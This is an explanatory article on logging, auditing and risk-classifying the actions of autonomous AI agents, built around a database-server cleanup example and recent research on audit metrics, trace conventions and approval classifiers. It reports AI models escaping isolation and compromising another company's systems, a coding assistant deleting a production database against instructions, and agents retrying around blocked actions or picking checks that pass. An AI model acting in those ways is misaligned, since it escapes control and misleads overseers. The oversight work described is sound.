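# Showing an operator what an autonomous agent is doing and what it has learned

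## The agent, its operator and the records between them

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, choosing each step itself. Companies run agents that write software, answer customers and change the settings of servers, networks and cloud accounts. An agent's operator is the person or team who is responsible for it while it runs and can stop it. An agent can take hundreds of actions while the operator is busy with something else. It can also save notes, scripts and procedures that change how it acts next time. An operator who wants to account for the agent's actions needs records of what it did and what it saved.

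People who delegate work have long needed to know how it is going. The law article *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats AI agents as a case of the principal-agent problem in economics, in which the person who delegates a job knows less about its progress than whoever does it. Monitoring is one of the usual remedies, but Kolt doubts that it carries over easily to AI agents, because they act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret.

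### One run of the loop

Every action an agent takes involves a model, a harness, a tool and a target. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that passes it messages and executes the actions it requests. A tool is something the harness can operate, such as a command line or a cloud provider's programming interface (API), and the target is the machine, account, file or service that the action affects. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the harness controls which information reaches the model, how actions run and what persists afterwards, including logs, memory records and generated files.

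Suppose that an operator looks after a database server, db-2, whose disk is 96% full, and asks an agent to free some space on it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request. For db-2 the steps would run like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the environment and the operator's request.
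2. The model returns either a closing message or a tool call, which is a single request to do something, with its arguments. Here it returns a call to run a command that shows disk usage on db-2.
3. The harness runs the command on db-2 and appends the output to the prompt. In Codex the call and its output carry the same identifier, which ties each result to the request behind it.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which returns the next call.

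Over several rounds, the agent lists the largest directories, inspects some files, deletes old logs and restarts a service. It restarts the service because Linux doesn't free a deleted file's space while a running process has the file open. The agent then saves a short procedure, or runbook, titled "disk cleanup" for the next full disk. Finally, the model returns a message with no tool call, such as "Freed space on db-2, usage is now 71%", and the loop stops.

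That sentence may be all the operator ever reads. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before the closing message, and that a software agent's main output is often what it changes on the machine. With an ordinary program, an operator could make up for a terse report by reading the code beforehand or running it again afterwards, but neither works well with an agent. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that nobody knows the length or course of an agent's run in advance, and that identical inputs lead to a different path on each run. A second attempt at freeing space on db-2 might remove different files.

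The wording of the request doesn't show how the agent interpreted it either. Steinder and Franke describe an agent that takes "clean up old records" as authority for a bulk deletion. "Free some space" likewise leaves open how old a log must be before the agent may delete it, and whether anyone still needs it. To learn how the agent interpreted the request, the operator depends on whatever somebody recorded at the time.

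### Where a record can come from

*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) notes in its glossary that a tool call is a structured request, not free text. Software can therefore log the call, replay it and trace it to a specific version of the tool. Replaying the calls repeats what the agent did without rerunning the model's choice of those calls.

A recorder can sit at several places along the loop. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog and propose their own record format, describe three ways to attach one. It can subscribe to hooks, the events that a harness emits when it submits a prompt or starts a tool call. It can read the transcript that many harnesses already keep. It can also act as a proxy that carries the model and tool calls and copies the traffic, which requires no cooperation from the harness.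 Recording can also happen at the target, since db-2 has its own system logs.

Where an entry is recorded largely determines what it can contain. An entry from inside the harness can connect a deletion to the operator's request and to the disk listing that came before it. The logs on db-2 might show only that some account removed certain files at a certain minute. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found this trade-off among logging designs. Most designs record activity from inside the agent's own software. A smaller group intercepts it at an outer boundary; AgentSight, for example, uses probes in the operating system's kernel. These outside records usually carry less information about the agent's task, so someone has to match them to it afterwards. Only a few designs combine the two approaches.

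One weakness of inside records is that the harness writes the account of its own work. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. *Hearsay* (2026) starts from the fact that any harness must call the model and act on its environment. A second writer, meaning a recorder outside the harness's control, can therefore keep its own copy at those two points.

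An agent's closing message and its prompt are poor substitutes for a record. The closing message is a self-report, which can be wrong. The prompt holds the whole conversation until it becomes too long, when Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for what went before. Some operators also can't rely on the model's provider for a copy. Bolin explains that Codex sends requests in a form that suits customers who have opted for zero data retention, whose data OpenAI does not store.

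### What the operator will want to know

The run on db-2 raises different questions at different times.

| When | Questions about db-2 | Record that should answer them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During the run | What is the agent doing now, and on which machine? Is it getting anywhere? Is it about to do something that nobody can undo? Is it waiting for an approval? | Live status view |
| The next day | Which files did it delete, and when? Who requested the work, and who approved it? What did the restart interrupt? Has anyone altered the entries since? | Audit trail |
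| Three months later | Where did the "disk cleanup" runbook come from? Has it changed? Which runs used it, and on which servers? Is it still correct? | Artefact register |

The live status view has to keep up with the agent, because a warning about a deletion is of little use once the files are gone. The audit trail can be slower, but it must hold up when somebody disputes it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have, and people want to know what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. On db-2, a developer might look for last week's logs and find them missing. She could have asked a human administrator about them, but an agent's session ends "leaving no colleague to ask", as Kainan and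 Hershman put it.

The runbook needs a register because it can have effects long after the run that produced it, and in other places. It is a learned artefact, meaning something the agent creates and keeps for later use. Suppose it contains an instruction to empty a certain directory, and another team has since begun to store backups there. An agent that follows the runbook in three months' time will delete the backups, perhaps on a different server. Steinder and Franke describe the same kind of delay within a single run, where a stale memory at step 3 shows up as a failure at step 18. The audit trail of the original run may well record that the runbook was saved, but nobody would have a reason to look there until after the damage.

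### Seeing, explaining, debugging and checking

All of these records provide visibility, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The paper distinguishes this from explainability, which is about understanding why a system generated a particular output. The "why" in the definition of visibility seems to mean the purpose of the use, in this case a full disk. With good visibility, the operator of db-2 has the list of deleted files. To learn why the model chose those files and left a larger set of old exports alone, the operator would need an explanation of the model itself. Without one, the operator can still restore the files, tighten the agent's permissions or stop the agent.

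Observability and auditability are also easy to confuse, partly because they often use the same data. Observability is the information engineers need to run and debug a system: timings, errors, resource use and traces, which are the linked records of a run. Auditability is evidence that lets other people check what happened, even if they have no reason to trust the engineers. A system can be easy to observe but hard to audit. Steinder and Franke note that cloud monitoring treats a service as healthy when it returns the standard success code. A cleanup that removes the wrong logs could return that code at every step. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a log shows an agent's database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

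Nian and colleagues give the most exact account of what an audit requires. Accountability, in their terms, is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility; auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible; auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from the evidence. They write the verdict that an audit should reach as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

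where s is the action, c the context in which it took place, ν the finding (comply or violate), r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. For the missing logs, s is the deletion, c includes any earlier attempt that a safeguard blocked, and r runs from the operator's request through the agent to the tool.

A gap in the record can prevent a verdict altogether, not just weaken it. Suppose a rule requires a person's approval before any deletion on a database server, but the log has nowhere to record approvals. Then ν has no value. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

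Their main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is close to true by definition, as they define the two words. Their list of conditions is more useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also adopts auditability as a principle. It makes developers of agents responsible for building the logging, and those who deploy an agent responsible for configuring it for their setting and protecting the logs. The operator of db-2 is a deployer, so a harness's default log settings cover at most the developer's share of the work.

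### The 2024 proposal, and what has changed

Chan and colleagues gave the subject much of its outline, though they had a wider audience in mind than one operator. They wanted regulators, the companies whose services agents use, and the public to be able to see what agents were doing. They assessed three kinds of measure:

- **Agent identifiers** show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. A header on an API request would do. With an identifier, the log of a service could distinguish an agent's restart command from an administrator's. An "agent card" could add details about the underlying system, the tools it can reach and the people behind it.
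- **Real-time monitoring** analyses activity as it happens, so that the company running the agent, or a company whose tool it uses, can flag or block a problem. Chan and colleagues expected automated monitoring to suit clear rules, such as limits on tools or spending, since it catches only what a system can recognise on the spot. It doesn't require anyone to store the activity.
- **Activity logs** keep certain inputs and outputs for later investigation. The company running the agent and the provider of a tool could each keep one. The former would help in understanding the agent's overall behaviour, the latter in understanding the effects of the tool.

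Monitoring and logs correspond fairly well to the live status view and the audit trail, but the artefact register has no real counterpart. Chan and colleagues mention logs of how an agent manages its memory, and they warn that logs may have to outlast the agent because a user could start another agent with the same memory. But they treat memory as one more thing to log and do not discuss reviewing or correcting what an agent has saved.

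They were also wary of their own proposals and called for further study rather than immediate adoption. One worry was privacy. If agents take over much of what people do, information about an agent is nearly information about its user, and it is easier to collect because it passes through a single company. They suggested collecting data in proportion to the risk of the activity, and limiting how many records any one reader can obtain and how detailed those records are. The problem also arises on a small scale on db-2, where a full record of the cleanup could include account names, file names and lines from customers' sessions.

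The other worry was concentrated power. A handful of companies supply most of the computing capacity, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only agents from certified companies, users would feel pressure to choose those companies, however invasive their logging. Chan and colleagues thought several remedies worth exploring, including voluntary standards and free, open-source identifiers.

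Deployment has advanced considerably since 2024, when Chan and colleagues wrote that agents sometimes struggled with even simple tasks. OpenAI released its first agent, which operated a web browser, in January 2025, a date Kolt treats as a turning point. Kainan and Hershman cite a statement by Google's chief executive that by April 2026 AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn. This figure is Google's own and covers writing code, not running servers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature model for governing them.

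Who can keep the records has also changed. Chan and colleagues focused on agents that a company runs as a service, where the company has the inputs and outputs by default, and discussed agents on users' own machines separately as a harder case. Codex runs its harness on the user's machine, and with zero data retention the only complete record may be there, if anyone keeps one.

Even a leading developer can lose control of agents it runs itself. Kainan and Hershman recount that in July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, reached shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent review found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they had no permission to share. Kainan and Hershman argue that isolation and tool access depend on the harness, not on the model's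 training, and that a model's provider does not choose the tools or credentials in someone else's system. On db-2, the operator makes those choices.

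## Deciding what to record about each action

An action record is the structured entry for one action. The operator has to choose its fields before the run, because information that no system captured at the time usually can't be recovered. Each field in the table provides information that the other fields don't.

| Field | What it holds | Question that depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command and arguments | The exact text that ran, and the directory it ran in | Did the agent ask for two files or a whole directory? |
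| Target | The machine and the files that the command matched | Which files does the operator have to restore? |
| Stated reason | The agent's explanation at the time of the call | How did the agent interpret "free some space"? |
| Action class and its source | The risk category, and the rule, person or model that chose it | Why did this call need a review when the last one didn't? |
| Approval | Who decided, when, and on which exact command | Did a person agree to this command or to an earlier version? |
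| Identity | The account whose permissions the command used, and the person who asked for the work | Whose access should the operator restrict? |
| Start and end times | When the command began and finished | Did the deletion come before or after the nightly backup? |
| Outcome | Exit code, output and the state of the target afterwards | Did the disk gain any space? |

The command alone often doesn't identify what it affected. When an agent runs `rm debug.log.*`, the shell replaces the pattern with the file names that match at that moment, and nobody can repeat the match once the files are gone. The record therefore also needs to list the matched files. Arguments can contain passwords, which the harness should mask before it writes the entry.

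The record of each action needs to identify both the account and the person. If the agent works under the operator's login, the logs on db-2 can't separate its commands from the operator's. The record also needs to show how the action's class was assigned, because a fixed rule and a model's guess deserve different amounts of trust. The agent writes the stated reason itself, and it may be false.

The harness should log the start of an action before running the command. If it logs the action only afterwards, a crash halfway through a deletion leaves no entry.

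### A complete record for db-2

For the deletion on db-2, a complete record could look like this:

```
record           act-0017 (record format 3)
run and trace    run-0412; trace 7c1e, span a94f, parent span 30bd
requested by     j.ortiz: "Free some space on db-2"
agent            ops-agent 2.3
tool call        shell, call-17
command          sudo rm -v -- /var/log/reportd/debug.log.*
directory        /home/svc-agent
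target           db-2, production database server
                   debug.log.1      125 GB, last written 2026-09-28
                   debug.log.2.gz   0.2 GB, last written 2026-09-21
stated reason    "These old debug logs are the largest files on the
                 disk and nothing uses them any more."
action class     irreversible change
class source     harness rule "file-delete", version 4
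earlier attempt  act-0016: rm -r /var/log/reportd
                   outcome: blocked, rule "no-recursive-delete"
approval         required; j.ortiz approved call-17 at 14:05:52 UTC
                   after seeing the exact command
identity         account svc-agent on db-2, root rights through sudo
started          2026-10-05 14:06:10.2 UTC
ended            2026-10-05 14:06:11.9 UTC
exit code        0
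output           removed debug.log.1, removed debug.log.2.gz
state before     both files present; disk 96% full
state after      harness check at 14:06:15 UTC:
                   both files absent; disk still 96% full;
                   process reportd has debug.log.1 open
```

### Exit code 0 and the state of the disk

An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and 0 means the program detected no errors. Here `rm` returned 0 and both files disappeared, but the disk is as full as before because reportd, a reporting service, still has the larger file open. An agent that relied on the exit code would tell the operator it had freed 125 GB. The restart that frees the space needs its own record.

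An exit code of 0 doesn't prove that a command deleted anything. `rm -f` returns 0 when the file doesn't exist, so a misspelt path looks like a successful deletion. When one command feeds its output to another, as in `rm -v old.log | tee cleanup.txt`, shells by default return the exit code of the last command, so the result can be 0 even if the deletion failed. A nonzero code can also mislead. If `rm` receives two files and can remove only one, it returns 1, and an agent that takes 1 to mean "nothing happened" will wrongly assume that both files are still there.

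A check of the resulting state measures the target again instead of relying on the exit code. On db-2, it would cover whether the files are gone, how full the disk is and, after the restart, whether reportd is running. The expected values should go into the record before the command runs, because an agent that chooses its test afterwards can choose one that passes. Even a good check can't confirm what it doesn't measure. Disk usage could have fallen to 71% because the agent deleted the wrong files, or because another job freed the space in the same minute.

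### Retries, blocked attempts and hand-offs

A log of only successful tool calls would include act-0017 but omit act-0016, in which the agent tried to delete the whole log directory. Nian and colleagues describe the same gap with an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't distinguish a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

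Automatic retries can hide real effects too. Suppose the restart of reportd times out and the harness repeats it. The service may have restarted twice, interrupting its users both times, but the log shows only one restart, marked "success". Each attempt needs its own entry, with a link to the previous attempt.

Hand-offs between agents leave a different gap in the record. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, Agent A passes a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The log contains B's call but doesn't show that A started the task or that the system selected the skill during the run. If the agent on db-2 passed the cleanup to a second agent that specialises in storage, the entry for the hand-off would need the original requester, the permissions passed with the task and the exact instructions. The exact instructions matter because the wording can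 change during the hand-off. For example, "free some space" may reach the second agent as "delete all logs older than a week".

A gap in a log is also ambiguous, because there may have been no approval step or the step may not have been recorded. Nian and colleagues think systems may need explicit markers at the start and end of each phase to distinguish these cases, and they leave this as an open measurement problem. An operator can partly resolve the ambiguity by forbidding blank fields, so that "approval: not required" is distinct from an approval that went unrecorded.

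### Measuring whether a record is good enough

Nian and colleagues quantify these gaps along five dimensions, one for each part of the verdict V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each dimension has two metrics.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | Action coverage rate (ACR): share of relevant actions with an entry. Record fidelity (RF): average share of the needed fields that those entries hold. |
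| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC): share of the run's phases that the log reveals. Gap burden (GB): total length of the phases it misses, in steps or in time. |
| Policy checkability (ν) | Did the action comply? | Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR): share of policies that the record can decide. Audit detection latency (ADL): time from a violation until the record is enough to establish it. |
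| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who or what was responsible? | Attribution completeness (AC): share of relevant actions with a full chain back to the requester. Attribution chain depth (ACD): average length of the chain that an auditor can recover. |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Integrity strength (IS): a scale from 0 for no protection to 3 for digital signatures. Verification cost (VC): time and computing needed to check the whole record. |

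The first two metrics are easy to work out for db-2:

ACR = relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions

RF = average, over the actions with an entry, of (needed fields recorded ÷ needed fields)

If we count five relevant actions in the run (the blocked deletion, the approval, the second deletion, the restart and the saving of the runbook), a plain log of executed calls contains only the last three, so ACR = 3/5 = 0.6. If reconstructing a call takes five fields (command, matched target, identity, time and resulting state) and the log keeps only the command and the time, RF = 2/5 = 0.4.

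Neither ACR nor RF means much without the other. A log that gave only the tool name for each of the five actions would have an ACR of 1 and an RF close to 0. RF also ignores actions with no entry, so a harness could raise it by dropping its worst entries. Phase coverage (LPC) is similarly incomplete without the gap burden. Nian and colleagues point out that an LPC of 0.9 could mean one missing step or a missing phase of 1,000 steps, and only the gap burden distinguishes them.

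Under the paper's definition, a run is auditable when seven of the metrics (ACR, RF, LPC, GB, SPDR, AC and IS) meet thresholds set by the deployer. The other three describe how slow or expensive an audit would be. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and the averages weight every relevant action equally. On a run of 1,000 actions, an ACR of 0.99 leaves out ten, and one of those could be the deletion. A separate threshold of 1 for irreversible actions seems safer than relying on one average for everything.

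The evidence that systems can meet such conditions comes mostly from the researchers' own tools. One of them, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs and stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so delay is not a good reason to leave out the arguments. Aegis recorded which component made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so hand-offs are still not fully recorded. Nian and colleagues have not yet audited all five dimensions on one deployed system.

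### "No deletion without prior approval"

Nian and colleagues give the exact condition for an undecidable rule in their Proposition 1. Let π be a policy that a program can check, F the set of fields required to decide it, and S the steps in the run whose entries could supply those fields. If S is not empty and some field in F is missing from the entries of every step in S, then

π(L) = ⊥

where L is the log and ⊥ means "undecidable from the record". The proof takes one step. Deciding π requires every field in F, and the entries taken together lack one of them, so no verdict follows. Nian and colleagues don't present this as a deep result, only as one with large consequences.

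For the rule "no deletion without prior approval", the relevant steps are deletions and approvals. The required fields are the kind of action, the identifier of the call, the time the deletion started, the approver's decision, the time of that decision and the call it covered. The verdict on db-2 depends on how many of these the log has:

- A log with only commands, machines, times and exit codes can't decide the rule, whether it has ten entries or ten million.
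- Adding a flag that reads "approved: yes" doesn't help, because someone could have approved the deletion after it happened, and the rule says "prior".
- Adding the time of the approval is enough only if the log also identifies the call. If a run contains two deletions and one approval, nobody can tell which deletion the approval covered.
- With all the fields, the check is a comparison. The operator approved call-17 at 14:05:52 and the deletion began at 14:06:10, so the agent complied. If the approval had come at 14:07, the agent would have violated the rule.

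The proposition gives a condition under which a verdict is impossible, but it doesn't guarantee a verdict when all the fields exist. It pools the fields of all the relevant steps, so a single recorded approval satisfies it even if nine other deletions have none on record. An operator should therefore apply the test to each deletion separately. Taken literally, the word "required" also makes the proposition class some decidable cases as undecidable. For example, if a rule demands both an approval and a backup, an entry showing that there was no backup proves a violation, even if the log has no field for approvals.

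All of this applies to rules that a program can check, which excludes rules like "Delete nothing that anyone still needs." Nian and colleagues list rules of that kind as an open problem.

Analysis after the fact can't supply a field that nobody recorded. The same researchers tested a method that embeds statistical signals in the text a model produces, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which part when the logs are missing. When every agent identifier was removed, the method scored about 22 to 24% on attribution, compared with 0 to 4% for the baselines. Even with a much higher score, it wouldn't show whether a deletion had been approved.

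### Traces, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

An operator can record all this as spans, which engineers already use to monitor software. A span is one timed step, with a name, a start, an end and a set of attributes. Every span except the first also includes its parent's identifier, so the spans of one run form a tree, called a trace. On db-2, the top span would cover the whole run, with a child span for each request to the model and each tool call. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a common format for this data, and its semantic conventions define the names and meanings of the attributes.

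OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span named `execute_tool` for a tool call. It must include the operation's name and, if the call failed, the type of error. The conventions recommend adding the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and result are opt-in, and the conventions warn that they may contain sensitive information. With these defaults, the span for the deletion would record "shell tool, call-17, 1.7 seconds, no error", but not the command. The span also has no standard attribute for the matched files, the account, the action class, the approval or the resulting state, so the operator has to add custom attributes or keep a separate action record.

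OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store large or sensitive prompts and answers elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to them in the span. An action record can be stored separately in the same way. It should also be exempt from sampling, the practice of keeping only some traces to save money. Sampling does little harm to measurements of response times, but it could drop the only span that covers a deletion.

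The conventions are not yet stable. A notice on OpenTelemetry's site, *Moved*, directs readers to a new repository for everything on generative AI. Wang (2026) dates the move to June 2026 in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry. On 21 August the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, each release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative AI conventions. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved search for the old name would miss newer records without any error message.

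OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and calling agents. A span for calling an agent includes the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier, when these are available. Under the same document, existing tools should not switch to newer conventions by default. Two agents in one company may therefore use different names for the same thing, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

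Trace context links the logs of several agents. When the agent on db-2 calls the storage agent, it sends the identifiers of the trace and of its current span. The storage agent's harness puts the same trace identifier on its spans and records the caller's span as their parent. A search for the trace identifier then returns a single tree, even if the two harnesses write to different logs. Wang notes that the conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools, use the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Trace Context standard for this purpose.

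The chain breaks wherever a program fails to pass the identifiers on, for example when one agent hands over work by opening a ticket. It usually breaks at the target too. `rm` has no argument for a trace identifier, so the system logs on db-2 won't contain one unless the operator sets up another way to pass it along.

### How much vendors' kits record

Companies that sell development kits for agents each have their own trace format. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined how much of a decision an investigator could recover from six of them: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool use, OpenAI's Agents kit, MCP, and the OpenTelemetry format as Google's Vertex Agent Engine exports it. Solozobov ran one example trace from each through the Decision Trace Reconstructor, Solozobov's own open-source program, which classifies each of seven properties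 as full, partial, missing, or opaque (it exists but outsiders can't inspect it).

| Property | Equivalent on db-2 | Full | Partial | Missing | Opaque |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The request and the disk listing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy basis | The rule that applied to the deletion | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Operator identity | The person behind the request | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Authorization envelope | The limits of what the agent could do | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
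| Reasoning trace | The model's deliberation before the call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Output action | The `rm` command | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-condition state | The disk after the deletion | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The examples for Bedrock and OpenAI were 85.7% complete, those for LangSmith and Anthropic 71.4%, and those for Vertex and MCP 42.9%, counting each partial property as half. All six recorded what the agent did. They differed most in how fully they recorded which policy applied and what state the action left behind.

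These percentages don't rank the vendors, because each comes from a single handwritten demonstration with placeholder data, and Solozobov was the only annotator. The Bedrock example has a full policy basis because it includes a step that names a policy, "refund-policy-v3". Without that step, the property would count as missing even though the kit would be the same. The uniform result for reasoning also depends heavily on the definition, which covers the model's deliberation but excludes the step-by-step events that some vendors expose. Solozobov expects that real traces could be more complete or less complete than these examples.

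A few examples are enough to establish the narrower conclusion that a valid trace can lack the policy, the permission or the resulting state. Solozobov calls the assumption that a valid trace always includes all three the "container fallacy".

For comparison, the study applied the program to public reports of a July 2025 incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The reports were enough to recover the deletion and the operator's identity in full, but not the policy that applied or the limits of the agent's authority. Replit's internal logs may well contain more.

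An operator can avoid the study's main weakness by running the same test on a trace from their own agent. In the study, the program took less than ten seconds per example on an ordinary laptop. If the test shows that a property is missing, the operator can add a field for it before the next run.

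## Classifying actions by the harm they could do

The action class determines whether the harness runs a tool call at once, runs it and highlights it for the operator, or holds it until someone approves. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the aim is to let low-risk everyday actions run without friction and to stop higher-risk actions for review.

### Six commands on db-2

Existing schemes mostly grade actions by how hard they are to undo and how far their effects reach. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair Microsoft Azure's network, and classifies their actions as read-only, low-risk modification, high-risk modification or destructive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a scale of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible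 harm to a whole company scores 10.

For db-2, three questions are enough:

1. Can the operator undo the action? An action that changes nothing is read-only. A change is reversible if the operator has a working way back, and irreversible otherwise.
2. How much does it affect: one file, one service or many machines?
3. How sensitive is the target? Passwords, customer data, backups and security settings all count as sensitive.

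A call's class depends on whether it changes anything and whether the change can be reversed. By default, read-only calls run immediately, reversible changes run but are highlighted for the operator, and irreversible changes wait for approval. A call with a broad effect or a sensitive target is handled one level more strictly.

| Command | Class | Breadth and sensitivity | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
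| `df -h` | Read-only | Shows disk usage only | Run at once |
| `cat /etc/reportd/db.conf` | Read-only | Puts a database password into the prompt | Run and highlight |
| `mv /var/log/reportd/debug.log.2.gz /mnt/archive/` | Reversible change | One old log | Run and highlight |
| `systemctl restart reportd` | Reversible change | Interrupts everyone who uses the reports | Wait for approval |
| `rm -v -- /var/log/reportd/debug.log.*` | Irreversible change | Two logs of one service | Wait for approval |
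| `find /srv/scratch -type f -delete` | Depends on the target | Temporary files, or another team's backups | Highlight or wait |

The class of the last command depends on what is in the directory when the command runs. The deletion is reversible if the directory holds only temporary files that reportd can rebuild, but irreversible if it holds another team's backups. The harness therefore has to list the files before it assigns a class, and should treat the deletion as irreversible when it can't identify them.

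The operator can also lower an action's class by making the action reversible. For example, deleting debug logs becomes reversible if the agent first copies them to another disk. For this reason, Malik's system saves a device's configuration before changing it.

An action labelled "read-only" can still cause harm. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on infrastructure repairs, including the recovery of a damaged SQLite database. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt included a diagnostic step that could do damage. For example, opening the database before saving a copy of its write-ahead log, the file of recent changes, can discard the evidence needed for recovery.

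### Fixed rules, declared labels and models

A fixed rule compares the command with a pattern, such as `rm` followed by a path. It gives the same answer every time, and the operator can read it. Its main weakness is that it can't detect harm that doesn't appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which runs whatever steps a project's Makefile defines. It deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code and its history in another. A rule that matches only the command has to allow both or block both.

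Other prohibitions don't fit a pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites the instruction "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains. Users also write rules that permit too much. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run any Python script. OpenAI's documentation recommends narrow rules such as `cargo test` instead.

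The developer of a tool can also declare a label for it. In Malik's system, each tool declares the minimum permissions it needs and whether running it twice gives the same result, which matters for retries. The developer usually knows the tool best, but has to choose the label before anyone knows what the tool will act on. A file-deletion tool labelled "destructive" would make the agent wait for approval even to remove an empty temporary file. A general shell tool can't have a useful label, because it can run all six commands in the table. A label can also be wrong. In one of Wu and colleagues' test cases, a deployment tool also overwrites a source file. The tool's name doesn't reveal this, and a label that read "deploys the project" wouldn't have either. Their comparison included no system that relies mainly on declared labels, so it gives no error rate for such labels.

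The third method gives a model the user's request and the proposed call and asks it whether the request justifies the call. Unlike a pattern or a label, a model can distinguish a deletion that someone requested from one that nobody mentioned. But it can also fail in ways that are hard to predict. *Parallax* (2026) reports a small test by its developer in which a classifier applied to every type of action contributed to blocking 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks itself, because it had been trained on attackers' hidden instructions and not on tool calls.

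A model's errors can also change suddenly. According to Daniel Vaughan's personal blog post *Guardian false positive crisis* (2026), a July 2026 update to the prompt of Codex's reviewer made it flag ordinary uploads to private repositories as data theft, and OpenAI reverted the change. The record of each action should therefore include the versions of the classifier and its prompt, just as the db-2 record includes the version of its rule.

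In practice developers combine the methods. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file edits inside the project and a fixed list of tools that can't modify anything run without a check. The model checks shell commands and most other actions unless a narrow rule already allows them.

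### Classifying by observed effects

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid guessing what a command would do by running it first. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated container, then runs the command in that container without network access. It gives a separate model a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. Caper keeps the changes if the model allows the command. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

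The test used 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. The model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode. When the model had to predict the effects from the files instead of observing them, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but it again blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

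Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this test, and ran each task once per system. They acknowledge that a snapshot can't recall a message already sent or undo a write to another service. On db-2, the method would suit a cleanup script that the agent can try on a copy of the disk, but not the restart, because reportd's users would notice the trial.

### Error rates that developers published in 2026

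Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests of the models that approve actions in their coding agents. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks only requests to act outside Codex's sandbox, the restricted area where the agent can work freely. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test of auto mode, which had a much less favourable result.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
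| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode, employees' real sessions (Anthropic) | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, synthetic data theft (Anthropic) | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not part of the test |
| Auto mode, planted dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% of 1,053 | Not part of the test |
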